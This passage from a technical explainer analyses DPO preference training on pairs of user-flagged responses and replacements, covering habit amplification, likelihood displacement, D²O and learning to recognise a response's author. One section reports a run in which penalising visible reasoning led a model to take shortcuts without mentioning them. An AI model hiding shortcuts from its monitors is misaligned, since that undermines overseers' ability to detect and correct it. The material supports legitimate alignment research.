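*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula and points out that it holds even if human preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. It can therefore be used for flag-and-replacement pairs, which contain no human comparisons. The paper also shows that reinforcement learning would reach the same target if the reward for a response were $\log(p/q)$, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training on the pairs therefore rewards a response for appearing more often among the chosen halves than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason.

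The exponent makes the formula very sensitive. According to Pan and colleagues, developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1, so $1/\beta$ is between 10 and 33. If a response is twice as common among the chosen halves as among the rejected ones, its weight in the target doubles at β = 1, grows by a factor of 1,024 at β = 0.1, and grows by a factor of about ten billion at β = 0.03.

For flag-and-replacement pairs, the ratio splits into parts with different origins. Suppose the flagged responses come from the reference model, so that $q(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the flag rate. Suppose the writer of the replacements produces $y$ with probability $w(y)$, and a judge keeps it with probability $k(y)$. Then

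$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\left(\frac{w(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\cdot k(y)\cdot\frac{1}{f(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The first factor in the brackets reflects the writer's habits, the second the judge's tastes and the third the complaints. They all have the same exponent, so a judge that is twice as likely to keep one response as another moves the target as far as people who flag the first response half as often as the second. A judge that keeps 90% of the summaries with an invented date and 60% of the others multiplies the odds of an invented date by 1.5 at β = 1, and by 58 at β = 0.1.

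The independence assumption fails when the writer sees the flagged response, as it does in most rewriting methods. A rewrite of a long page about the bridge will reuse some of that page's sentences, and a filter that compares the two halves makes them more dependent. The best margins can then conflict, and DPO results in a compromise between them. The formula is still a good guide to which differences between the halves change the model, and in which direction.

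### When the model simply tries again

The simplest case is a replacement that is a fresh sample from the reference model, with no judge. Then $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $k = 1$, and only the flags remain:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(y)^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of bridge summary. In 50% of cases it writes a full page, and people flag 40% of those. In 30% it writes three sentences with an invented reopening date, and people flag 10% of those (a rounder figure than the 1% in the earlier example). In the remaining 20% it writes three accurate sentences, which mention that the council has not announced a date. People flag 20% of those because some readers are annoyed not to get one.

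At β = 1, each starting share is divided by its flag rate. That gives 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, 0.3/0.1 = 3 and 0.2/0.2 = 1, which add up to 5.25. The target shares are these numbers divided by 5.25.

| | Full page | Short, invented date | Short, accurate | A response gains if its flag rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 40% | 10% | 20% | |
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Target, β = 1 | 24% | 57% | 19% | 19% |
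| Target, β = 0.5 | 8% | 79% | 13% | 16% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | under 0.001% | 99.93% | 0.07% | 11% |

Training most favors the response that people flag least, which here has a fault that most of them don't see. The accurate summary becomes less likely, even though its flag rate of 20% is below the model's overall rate of 27%. As β shrinks, a response needs a lower flag rate to gain probability, until only responses close to the least-flagged one gain any.

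The target depends only on the ratios between flag rates. If everybody became half as likely to flag anything, every $f(y)$ would halve and the target would stay the same. A drop in a response's flag rate from 2% to 1% therefore moves the target as much as a drop from 80% to 40%. This is a problem in practice, because low flag rates are the hardest to measure.

Won and colleagues work from the same relationship in the opposite direction. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, fix the distribution $\pi^*$ that they want to end up with, and ask which rejected responses would train the model towards it. Their answer is

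$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z'}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\,\beta}}$$

where $Z'$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is the target formula with $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, solved for $q$. They tested it on a toy model that assigned probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes. When they generated the rejected outcomes from this formula, DPO recovered the intended target and came closer to it than four other losses did.

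With complaints, nobody can choose $q$, but the formula shows how often people would have to flag each kind of summary for training to turn out well. Suppose the developers want 80% of the summaries to be short and accurate and 10% to be of each of the other two kinds. At β = 1, people would have to flag the full page 20 times as often as the accurate summary, and the summary with the invented date 12 times as often. At β = 0.1, much smaller differences would be enough. If people flagged 20% of the accurate summaries, they would only have to flag 27% of the full pages and 26% of the summaries with an invented date. With a low β, small differences in how often people flag each kind are therefore enough, but they have to be in the right direction, and in the example they aren't.

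Google has reported a training run in which a model mentioned shortcuts less often but showed more signs of taking them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Further details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty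 caused the change.

This was a small run, separate from any production model, and it involved no user complaints. But the pressure was similar, because training penalised visible shortcuts more heavily than hidden ones. The odds that a shortcut went unmentioned grew by a factor of about 4.5. In the DPO formula with β = 0.1, a difference of only 16% between the flag rates of mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts would produce the same shift.

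### Responses that nobody flags

If people never flag a particular response, the formula divides by zero. That response can be chosen in a pair but never rejected, so the model can always lower the loss by making it more likely relative to the flagged responses. The loss approaches a lower limit without reaching it, and in the limit all the probability goes to responses that people never flag. If there are several such responses, no pair compares them with each other, so the loss doesn't determine how the probability is divided among them.

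Nearly every replacement in a real dataset is in this position. Two long responses are almost never identical, so each replacement typically appears once, as chosen, and never as rejected. A perfectly flexible model could bring the loss close to zero by memorising which text was on which side, without learning anything about length or dates. Real models avoid this to some extent because they treat similar texts similarly, so a flag on one page-long summary also counts against others. They also end up well short of the target, partly because developers end training long before the loss is as low as it could go.

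The opposite problem occurs when a good response never appears in the data. Pan and colleagues show that, in their idealised setting, DPO leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. If the model never writes a short, accurate summary, complaints about other kinds of summary won't directly teach it to write one, however many there are. Real models can still learn to do so indirectly, from texts that share some of its features, but they can also learn unintended things this way.

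### When the writer has its own habits

A model that rewrites a response after reading a complaint is likely to begin with an apology. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses begin with one, and people are equally likely to complain about responses with and without an apology, so 20% of the flagged responses begin with one too. Suppose also that 40% of the rewrites begin with an apology, and that they differ from the flagged responses in no other way.

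For a trait like this, the target formula becomes a rule about odds:

$$\text{target odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{odds among chosen}}{\text{odds among rejected}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reference odds of an apology are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds among the replacements are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which is 2.67 times the odds among the flagged responses. At β = 1, the target odds are 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67, so 40% of responses contain an apology, the same share as in the replacements. For other values of β, the factor of 2.67 is raised to the power 1/β, so the share rises to 64% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1.

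No user asked for an apology, and the rewriter included one less than half the time. The model still ends up apologising almost every time because DPO uses any difference between the chosen and rejected responses to tell them apart, and here the apology is the only difference. In real training, the responses would differ in other ways too, so DPO wouldn't have to rely on apologies alone, but the ideal target would still contain just as many of them.

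The rule also implies that one round of training doesn't change how common a trait is if the trait is equally common in the chosen and rejected responses, however common it is overall. If 90% of a model's responses contain a bulleted list, so will 90% of its fresh samples. If people flag responses with and without lists at the same rate, the share stays at 90% for any β. Training on fresh samples therefore makes a trait more common only if people flag responses with it less often than responses without it.

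Even then, a small difference can be enough. Suppose 60% of a model's answers on some political question lean one way, and people flag 20% of those and 22% of the rest. The share leaning that way rises from 60% to 62% at β = 1, and to 80% at β = 0.1. The two-point gap in flagging rates might only reflect which users happen to complain.

People can also counteract a writer's habit through what they flag, but only if they flag it disproportionately often. To keep apologies at 20% in the example, apologies would have to appear in 40% of the flagged responses, the same share as in the replacements. Since only 20% of the model's responses contain an apology, people would have to flag those responses 2.7 times as often as the others. If they found apologies mildly irritating and flagged them one and a half times as often, apologies would still become more common.

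The problem is worse when the flagged responses come from a different model. Suppose the reference model and the rewriter both apologise 40% of the time, so the rewriter adds no habit, but the users were complaining about an older chatbot that apologised only 10% of the time. The odds of an apology are then six times as high among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. At β = 1, the pairs train the model towards apologising 80% of the time, twice the rate of either the reference model or the rewriter.

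DRIFT has roughly this structure, since its rejected responses come from ChatGPT. Training can therefore amplify any difference between the model's style and ChatGPT's, including harmless quirks. RLHI avoided most of this by having Llama write both responses in each pair. But no user had flagged the Llama responses, so the flag rate drops out of the formula, and a complaint can influence the target only by changing the rewrite.

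Developers can find out in advance which traits training might exaggerate by counting them in the chosen responses, the rejected responses and fresh samples from the reference model. In RLHI, the instruction not to mention the feedback presumably kept apologies out of the replacements, and removing a habit this way keeps training from exaggerating it. The remaining habits matter more if developers repeat the procedure, because the trained model then writes the next replacements.

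### How good the chosen half must be

Response quality enters the formula only through how often good and bad responses are chosen or rejected. Two groups of researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions about how good the chosen responses need to be, and both started from the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for the Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI.

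Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They gathered several responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, had a reward model score them, and sorted five responses per prompt into tiers from best to worst. When they kept the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one, AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When they kept the worst response as rejected and varied the chosen one, the scores ranged from 25.8 to 36.5.

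Changing the chosen response also changes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so a second experiment tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held constant.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a mediocre chosen response is good enough if it is better than the rejected one. For most of their pairs, they took the chosen response from a small model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. They assumed the larger model's response would usually be better and didn't check each pair. When they had GPT-4o judge the pairs in their best dataset, it agreed with this assumption 80.5% of the time.

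That dataset paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training on it raised the Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself averaged only 57.5, about the same as the Tülu model before this training.

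| Study | Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | None (untrained) | None | 12.7 |
| | Low tier | Worst tier | 25.8 |
| | Best tier | High tier | 33.6 |
| | Best tier | Worst tier | 36.5 |
| Geng and colleagues | None (untrained) | None | 12.2 |
| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 0.5B | 15.8 |
| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B | 36.1 |
| | Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | 32.8 |

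In a separate test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which it had written the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had written the rejected ones. No chosen response was therefore better than what the model could already write. Preference training still raised its average on eight benchmarks slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

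The target formula can produce this effect. Suppose the model in training answers 60% of questions correctly, while 50% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones are correct. Imitating the chosen answers would pull the model down to 50%. The odds of a correct answer are 1 among the chosen answers and 0.43 among the rejected ones, a ratio of 2.33. DPO's target at β = 1 multiplies the model's own odds of 1.5 by this ratio, which gives odds of 3.5, or 78% correct. The target is above 60% because the chosen answers are correct more often than the rejected ones, even though they are correct less often than the model's own.

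Pan and colleagues support their view with a special case of the same formula. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, then $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the target is $p$, so the model learns to write exactly like the chosen responses and can't do better. But this limit depends on both conditions. At β = 0.1 the target overshoots $p$, as it did with the apologies, and it can also overshoot $p$ when the rejected responses are worse than the model's own, as in the example with the questions.

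In their second argument, they show that if the chosen responses stay fixed while the current model keeps writing new rejected ones, training with a small β is almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. Lowering the probability of responses sampled at random from the model has no effect on average, because no response is singled out and the probabilities have to add up to 1. All the useful information therefore comes from the chosen responses. Consistent with this, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval in their experiment, and plain imitation scored 35.8.

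Complaints change this, because flagged responses are not a random sample. When the replacements are fresh samples from the reference model, raising their probability does nothing on average at the first step of training, so all the useful information comes from the rejected responses. The finding that the rejected responses hardly matter therefore can't carry over to this case, where they are the only source of information from humans.

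The experimental results are also closer to each other than the two conclusions suggest. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, even the low-tier chosen responses doubled the AlpacaEval score. Geng and colleagues found a limit to how weak the chosen responses can be. Those from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much worse than the Tülu model, raised the 11-benchmark average by only 2.1 points, a third of the improvement from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

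They also compared 21 datasets built from every combination of seven Qwen models. A larger gap helped until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and made little difference beyond that. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, improving them further didn't help much either. Both sets of results would make sense if the gaps in the other study were already past the point where widening them helped, while many of its chosen responses were still worse than the model's own. The two groups measured quality on different scales, so this is only a plausible reading.

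The two studies still disagree about the effect of excellent chosen responses. Pan and colleagues would expect them to keep improving the trained model, but in the 21 datasets, chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model were little better for training than those from the 3-billion-parameter one. When the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were paired with those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter models, training made the Tülu model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses in each pair were so much better than the Tülu model's own writing that DPO taught it to avoid good responses. The studies may disagree partly because they use different tests. One relies mainly on AlpacaEval, and the other on an average that includes mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

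In flag-and-replacement pairs, the replacement therefore only has to be about as good as what the model already writes and better than the flagged response in the ways that matter. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the model learns from every consistent difference between the two responses and can exaggerate a difference well beyond what the examples show.

Geng and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model wrote about six headings per response, and training it to imitate the three-heading responses reduced this to 4.4. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81, and nearly every word became its own heading. The ideal target for these pairs contains only responses with three headings, since all the chosen responses had three.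 The real model learned that more headings were better, even beyond three.

Their mathematical explanation gives a further reason for caution when a model writes its own replacements. They studied a simple classifier that learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. Both teachers make mistakes, but in a problem with many dimensions these are usually unrelated to the student's mistakes, so they do little harm and the difference in accuracy moves the student in the right direction. Training can go wrong when the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. This is much more likely if the student is also the better teacher, as it roughly is in DRIFT.

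In the bridge example, suppose an invented date appears in 5% of the reference model's summaries, 5% of the flagged pages and 10% of the replacements. The replacements are shorter, as the user wanted, and most people would call them better on average. At β = 1, the share of summaries with an invented date doubles to 10% in the target. At β = 0.1 it reaches 99%, and the result could still score higher on a benchmark that rewards the right length.

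## Choosing a loss, and how real training misses the calculated target

The target is calculated for unlimited pairs and a perfectly flexible model. Real training uses a few thousand pairs, stops early, and adjusts parameters that all responses share, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of responses that aren't in any pair. How far the result is from the target depends partly on the loss. Developers can train the model to make the flagged responses less likely, to imitate the replacements, or to do both at once. They can do both with DPO or with D²O, which contrasts each flagged response with a group of replacements.

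### Using only half of the pair

Training only against the flagged responses relies entirely on what people rejected. Because probabilities must add up to 1, lowering a flagged response's probability raises the probability of others, and a complaint doesn't determine which ones should gain.

A model gives each option a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p$ with an exponential formula called the softmax. One training step against a flagged option $j$ changes the scores by

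$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,(1-p_j), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq j)$$

where η is the size of the step. The options that were already likely get the largest boost.

Suppose the complaints about page-long bridge summaries were made about an older chatbot, and the model in training rarely writes a full page. It writes three sentences with an invented date 60% of the time, three accurate sentences 30% of the time, something shorter 9% of the time and a full page 1% of the time. If each kind of summary is a single option, one step against the full page with η = 1 raises the probability of the summary with the invented date to 68% and lowers that of the accurate summary to 25%. The accurate summary loses far more probability than the full page, even though nobody complained about it.

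The outcome is better when the model often makes the mistake itself. If the full page had started at 60% and the other three at 30%, 9% and 1%, the same step would have cut the full page to 44% and raised all the others.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* calls this the squeezing effect. A later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), shows that when training pushes down one output, the most likely output always gains probability, and gains more if the output pushed down was already improbable. Another model's responses tend to be less probable under the model being trained, so complaints about them are riskier to use than complaints about the model's own responses.

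*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents a method that handles positive and negative feedback separately and reports stable learning from negative feedback alone. Stability keeps the model from collapsing, but the model's existing tendencies still determine what it writes in place of the flagged responses.

Imitating the replacements gives the model a definite example to follow but never uses the flagged response, so the complaint affects training only if it influenced the replacement. If a replacement has the right length but includes an invented date, the model learns to copy both. In RLHI, imitation also did worse than DPO on the same replacements.

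### D²O: one flagged response against eleven replacements

Duan and colleagues designed D²O, short for distributional dispreference optimisation, to learn from responses that people had labelled harmful without using any that people had preferred. For one flagged response $y^-$ and $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ written by the model, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\bar h - \alpha\,h_2(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \bar h = \frac{h_1(x,y_1)+\dots+h_1(x,y_K)}{K}$$

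Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the same log-ratios as in the DPO loss, but each can have its own reference model, a more harmful one for the replacements ($h_1$) and a less harmful one for the flagged response ($h_2$). The setting α plays the same role for the flagged response as β does for the replacements. In the main experiments, both reference models were the original model, and α and β were both 0.1. With these settings, the loss differs from DPO's only in using an average over $K$ replacements instead of a single chosen response.

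Averaging makes odd replacements less influential. Suppose ten of eleven replacements have a DPO margin of 2 over the flagged response and the last has a margin of −3, perhaps because it is garbled. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so if these are eleven separate pairs, the last one gets about 44% of the total weight. D²O gives each replacement an equal share, or 9%. However, if all eleven replacements open with an apology, averaging does not reduce the apology's influence.

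The test used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators had labelled responses to risky requests as safe or unsafe. Duan and colleagues took one unsafe response to each of 14,016 prompts. For comparison, they had Alpaca write 11 responses per prompt (154,176 in total) with instructions to avoid, for example, anything dangerous, illegal or socially biased. They adapted these "moral instructions" from Constitutional AI and left them out during training, so the model had to learn to behave as if it had received them.

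The table compares D²O with other ways of using the data. One reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better) and another scored helpfulness (higher is better). Neither scale has a natural unit. GPT-4 also compared each trained model with the original Alpaca, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won. Ties don't count as wins.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
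|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on flagged responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO loss with the chosen half removed | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Imitation of the replacements | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | −10.43 | 45.5% |
| DPO, flagged responses and replacements | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
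| D²O, same data | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Gradient ascent makes the flagged responses less likely, with no limit. Duan and colleagues warn that this can make a model useless, but their version included some ordinary training to counteract the effect, and it left Alpaca almost unchanged. Imitation did more damage, cutting Alpaca's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 38.6% to 27.0%, where guessing would give 25%. The drop may be partly due to imitation's learning rate, which was 100 times as high as DPO's. Imitation did little harm to the MMLU scores of the other two models in the study.

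D²O reduced harmfulness the most, even compared with DPO on the full human-labelled dataset of about 297,000 pairs, which scored −3.16. It also made Alpaca less helpful, while DPO on the same data left helpfulness almost unchanged. D²O's advantage over DPO depended on the settings. With α and β at 0.15 instead of 0.1, D²O's harmfulness score was −2.25, worse than DPO's −2.97.

The scoring probably favours methods trained on this dataset. Both reward models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF annotations, so the harmfulness scorer had learned to penalise the kind of response that D²O had learned to avoid. The harmfulness scorer was also only about 70% accurate on that dataset's test set. On ArmoRM, a more general reward model, D²O improved Alpaca's score from 2.08 to 2.24, but DPO on the pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 reached 2.28.

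Two students also rated responses to 200 test prompts without knowing which model had written them. They found D²O's responses the least harmful and about as helpful as those of the model trained on the full human dataset. Their ratings agreed closely. This is good evidence that D²O made Alpaca safer, but it doesn't show that D²O is a better loss than DPO, because the students didn't rate the model trained with DPO on the same data.

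### Did the flags or the instructions do the work?

Without the moral instructions, D²O lowered harmfulness by only 0.27 points, compared with 5.63 points with them. Nobody had endorsed the replacements, but people had written the instructions used to generate them, and those instructions seem to have supplied much of what the model learned. The uninstructed replacements may have cancelled out part of the flags' effect, since removing the chosen side altogether gave a score of −0.91, much better than the 1.09 with uninstructed replacements. Alpaca's ordinary answers to risky requests were presumably often harmful, and D²O was making them more likely.

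Another comparison suggests that the human flags helped. DPO with human-flagged responses on the rejected side reached −2.97, while DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 reached only −0.73. Duan and colleagues conclude that human labels on bad responses are especially valuable. But the first dataset also had eleven chosen responses per prompt while the second had one, and Alpaca apparently wrote the second set without moral instructions. Those instructions made so much difference elsewhere that their absence could explain much of this gap. A fair test would keep the instructed replacements and change only who flagged the rejected responses.

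Both the flagged responses and the instructed replacements probably contributed to the drop in harmfulness. Training against the flagged responses alone lowered it by about 2.3 points, imitating the replacements lowered it by 2.8, and DPO on the two together lowered it by 4.3.

Results on other models were mixed. Qwen2-1.5B improved from 5.61 to −3.81. Phi-3-mini, which had already had preference training, barely changed, from −14.93 to −15.13, and simple imitation did slightly better. When Duan and colleagues added replacements that GPT-4o had screened for quality, Phi-3-mini's helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78 with little change in harmfulness. That makes sense, because harm flags contain little information about what a helpful answer looks like. There seems to be no published test of D²O on a much stronger model.

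### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the margin between the two responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. The table adds two possible results of training, with the loss calculated at β = 1.

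| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.29 |
| Both fall | 20% | 0.5% | 79.5% | 0.10 |

The last result has the lowest loss, although the chosen response is half as likely as before. Most of the probability has gone to responses that nobody flagged and no judge examined. In the idealised calculation, responses that appear in no pair keep their original probability, so real training has missed the target here.

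Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the problem likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to agree or disagree with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

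The reason is how a model scores words. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and each word in its vocabulary has its own list. The model scores a word by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Training on a pair shifts the text's list in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's.

Suppose "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5), where the first number represents negation. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), so the negation they share cancels out. A step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 0.5. "Yes" rises because the step favors words with a lower second number, which is the only number that distinguishes "Never" from "No", and the second number for "Yes" is negative.

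The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in a set. A model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to make the model refuse.

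Pairs in which a person flagged a harmful answer and a refusal replaced it should be safer, because the two responses have opposite meanings. Other pairs of flagged answers and replacements are at greater risk. If a rewrite corrects only one date in a summary, the pair isolates the error clearly, but the two texts are nearly identical.

To find risky pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal lists over all the tokens of the chosen response, giving $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected response, giving $H^-$. They then calculate

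$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how closely the two totals align, and the second subtracts the squared size of the chosen response's total. Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement in all the models tested, but the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a long rejected response and a short chosen one, like the page-long bridge summary and its three-sentence replacement.

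Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Few developers would want to discard 85% of their complaints, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping the difficult pairs and training on them differently.

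### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

The simplest fix is to add an imitation term that rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, this prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs worked better. Cho and colleagues point out that at common settings the imitation term pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the training becomes mostly imitation.

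Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Its loss replaces the rejected response's current probability with a mixture of the current and original probabilities. With an equal mixture, a rejected response that started at 10% can never count as less than 5%. In the table's example, the intended result then has a loss of 0.41, while the result where both probabilities fall has a loss of 0.72, which is higher than before training. On IFEval, Bounded-DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 74.3, compared with 72.7 for DPO. They ran each method only once, so a gap that small could be chance.

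*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) adds a gate that weakens the push against a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. In a 410-million-parameter model, ordinary DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.9, making a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. With the gate, the average rose by 1.2 or 1.3. Cal-DPO, an older method without a gate, raised it by 1.0.

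*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a loss term to limit those drops. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. The new loss reduced displacement in experiments, but the paper proves only that its condition for preventing displacement is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

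All these methods treat a fall in the chosen response's probability as a failure, which is reasonable when someone has endorsed the response. But if an unendorsed replacement contains an invented date, a loss that keeps the replacement's probability from falling will also preserve the date. Developers using unendorsed replacements therefore have more reason to check them before adding an imitation term than with plain DPO.

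Displacement is also often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO regularly improves general benchmarks, which suggests that the lost probability often goes to responses about as good as the chosen one. Displacement is more likely to do harm when few answers are acceptable. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies have found that DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning.

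### Learning to recognise the author

If a flagged response is paired with one from a stronger model, the model being trained can reduce the loss by learning to tell the two authors apart, without learning what was wrong with the flagged response. Such pairs may therefore be no safer than pairs of similar responses.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts each time and varied the source of the chosen and rejected responses. After DPO training, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o gave its highest harm rating. The table shows the average share of these answers across the six models.

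| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own, picked by a reward model | Model's own, picked by a reward model | 14% |
| Any of 11 models, picked by a reward model | Any of 11 models, picked by a reward model | 22% |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Human-rejected, from the dataset | 26% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 55% |
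| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Model's own | 56% |

Models trained on pairs that used GPT-4o's responses gave nearly four times as many harmful answers as models trained on self-written pairs. All the methods scored about the same on general benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the difference.

The training curves suggest that the models were learning to tell responses apart by author. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses nearly perfectly. In DPO, the gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and this factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 at a margin of 5. If style alone produces that margin, the pair has almost no further effect on the model, even if the fault it was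 supposed to correct remains.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify which features the models were using. The rate of harmful answers stayed at about half or higher when they matched the average length of the two responses, cleaned up their formatting, or matched their relevance to the prompt. So recognising the author is the likely explanation, though it hasn't been proven.

The self-written pairs also had an advantage unrelated to authorship, because a reward model had picked the best and worst of several responses, while nobody had checked that GPT-4o's response was safer than the one it was paired with. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison, because a reward model picked those pairs too. They led to 22% harmful answers, compared with 14% for the self-written pairs. Selection may account for more of the gap than authorship does.

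The two rows with human-preferred responses are the most relevant to complaints. Both used chosen responses from the same human-labelled dataset, but replacing the human-rejected responses with the model's own raised the share of harmful answers from 26% to 56%. Human approval of the chosen responses didn't prevent this increase. Human judgement of the rejected responses may have mattered, or the original pairs may have worked better because the two responses in each pair had more similar authors.

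Developers therefore need pairs that are similar in style but clearly different in the fault. Wang and colleagues got the safest models from moderately separable pairs, in which a simple classifier could tell the chosen response from the rejected one some of the time. The easiest way to get such pairs from complaints is probably to collect complaints about the current model's own responses and have the same model write the replacements. Old complaints about another chatbot can still help find prompts and faults, but that chatbot's responses work poorly as the rejected half of a pair.

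### Warning signs during training

Most training software reports the loss and the margin between chosen and rejected responses, and both can improve while the model gets worse. In the comparison by Mouiche and Bahi, the two methods with the largest margins were also among those that lost the most probability on the chosen responses. A few other measurements are more informative:

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to do |
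|---|---|---|
| The chosen responses steadily lose probability | Likelihood displacement | Read new samples to see what has replaced them |
| The rejected responses become extremely unlikely while the model's top answer gains | Squeezing | Stop earlier, or limit the push on the rejected side |
| The loss is close to zero after a few steps | The model may be recognising the author | Check whether a simple classifier can separate the two sides |
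| A few tokens account for most of the fall in probability | Outlier tokens | Look for formatting marks or unusual phrases in the pairs |
| Benchmarks hold steady but refusals fall | Safety has weakened | Test with harmful requests, including ones not used in training |

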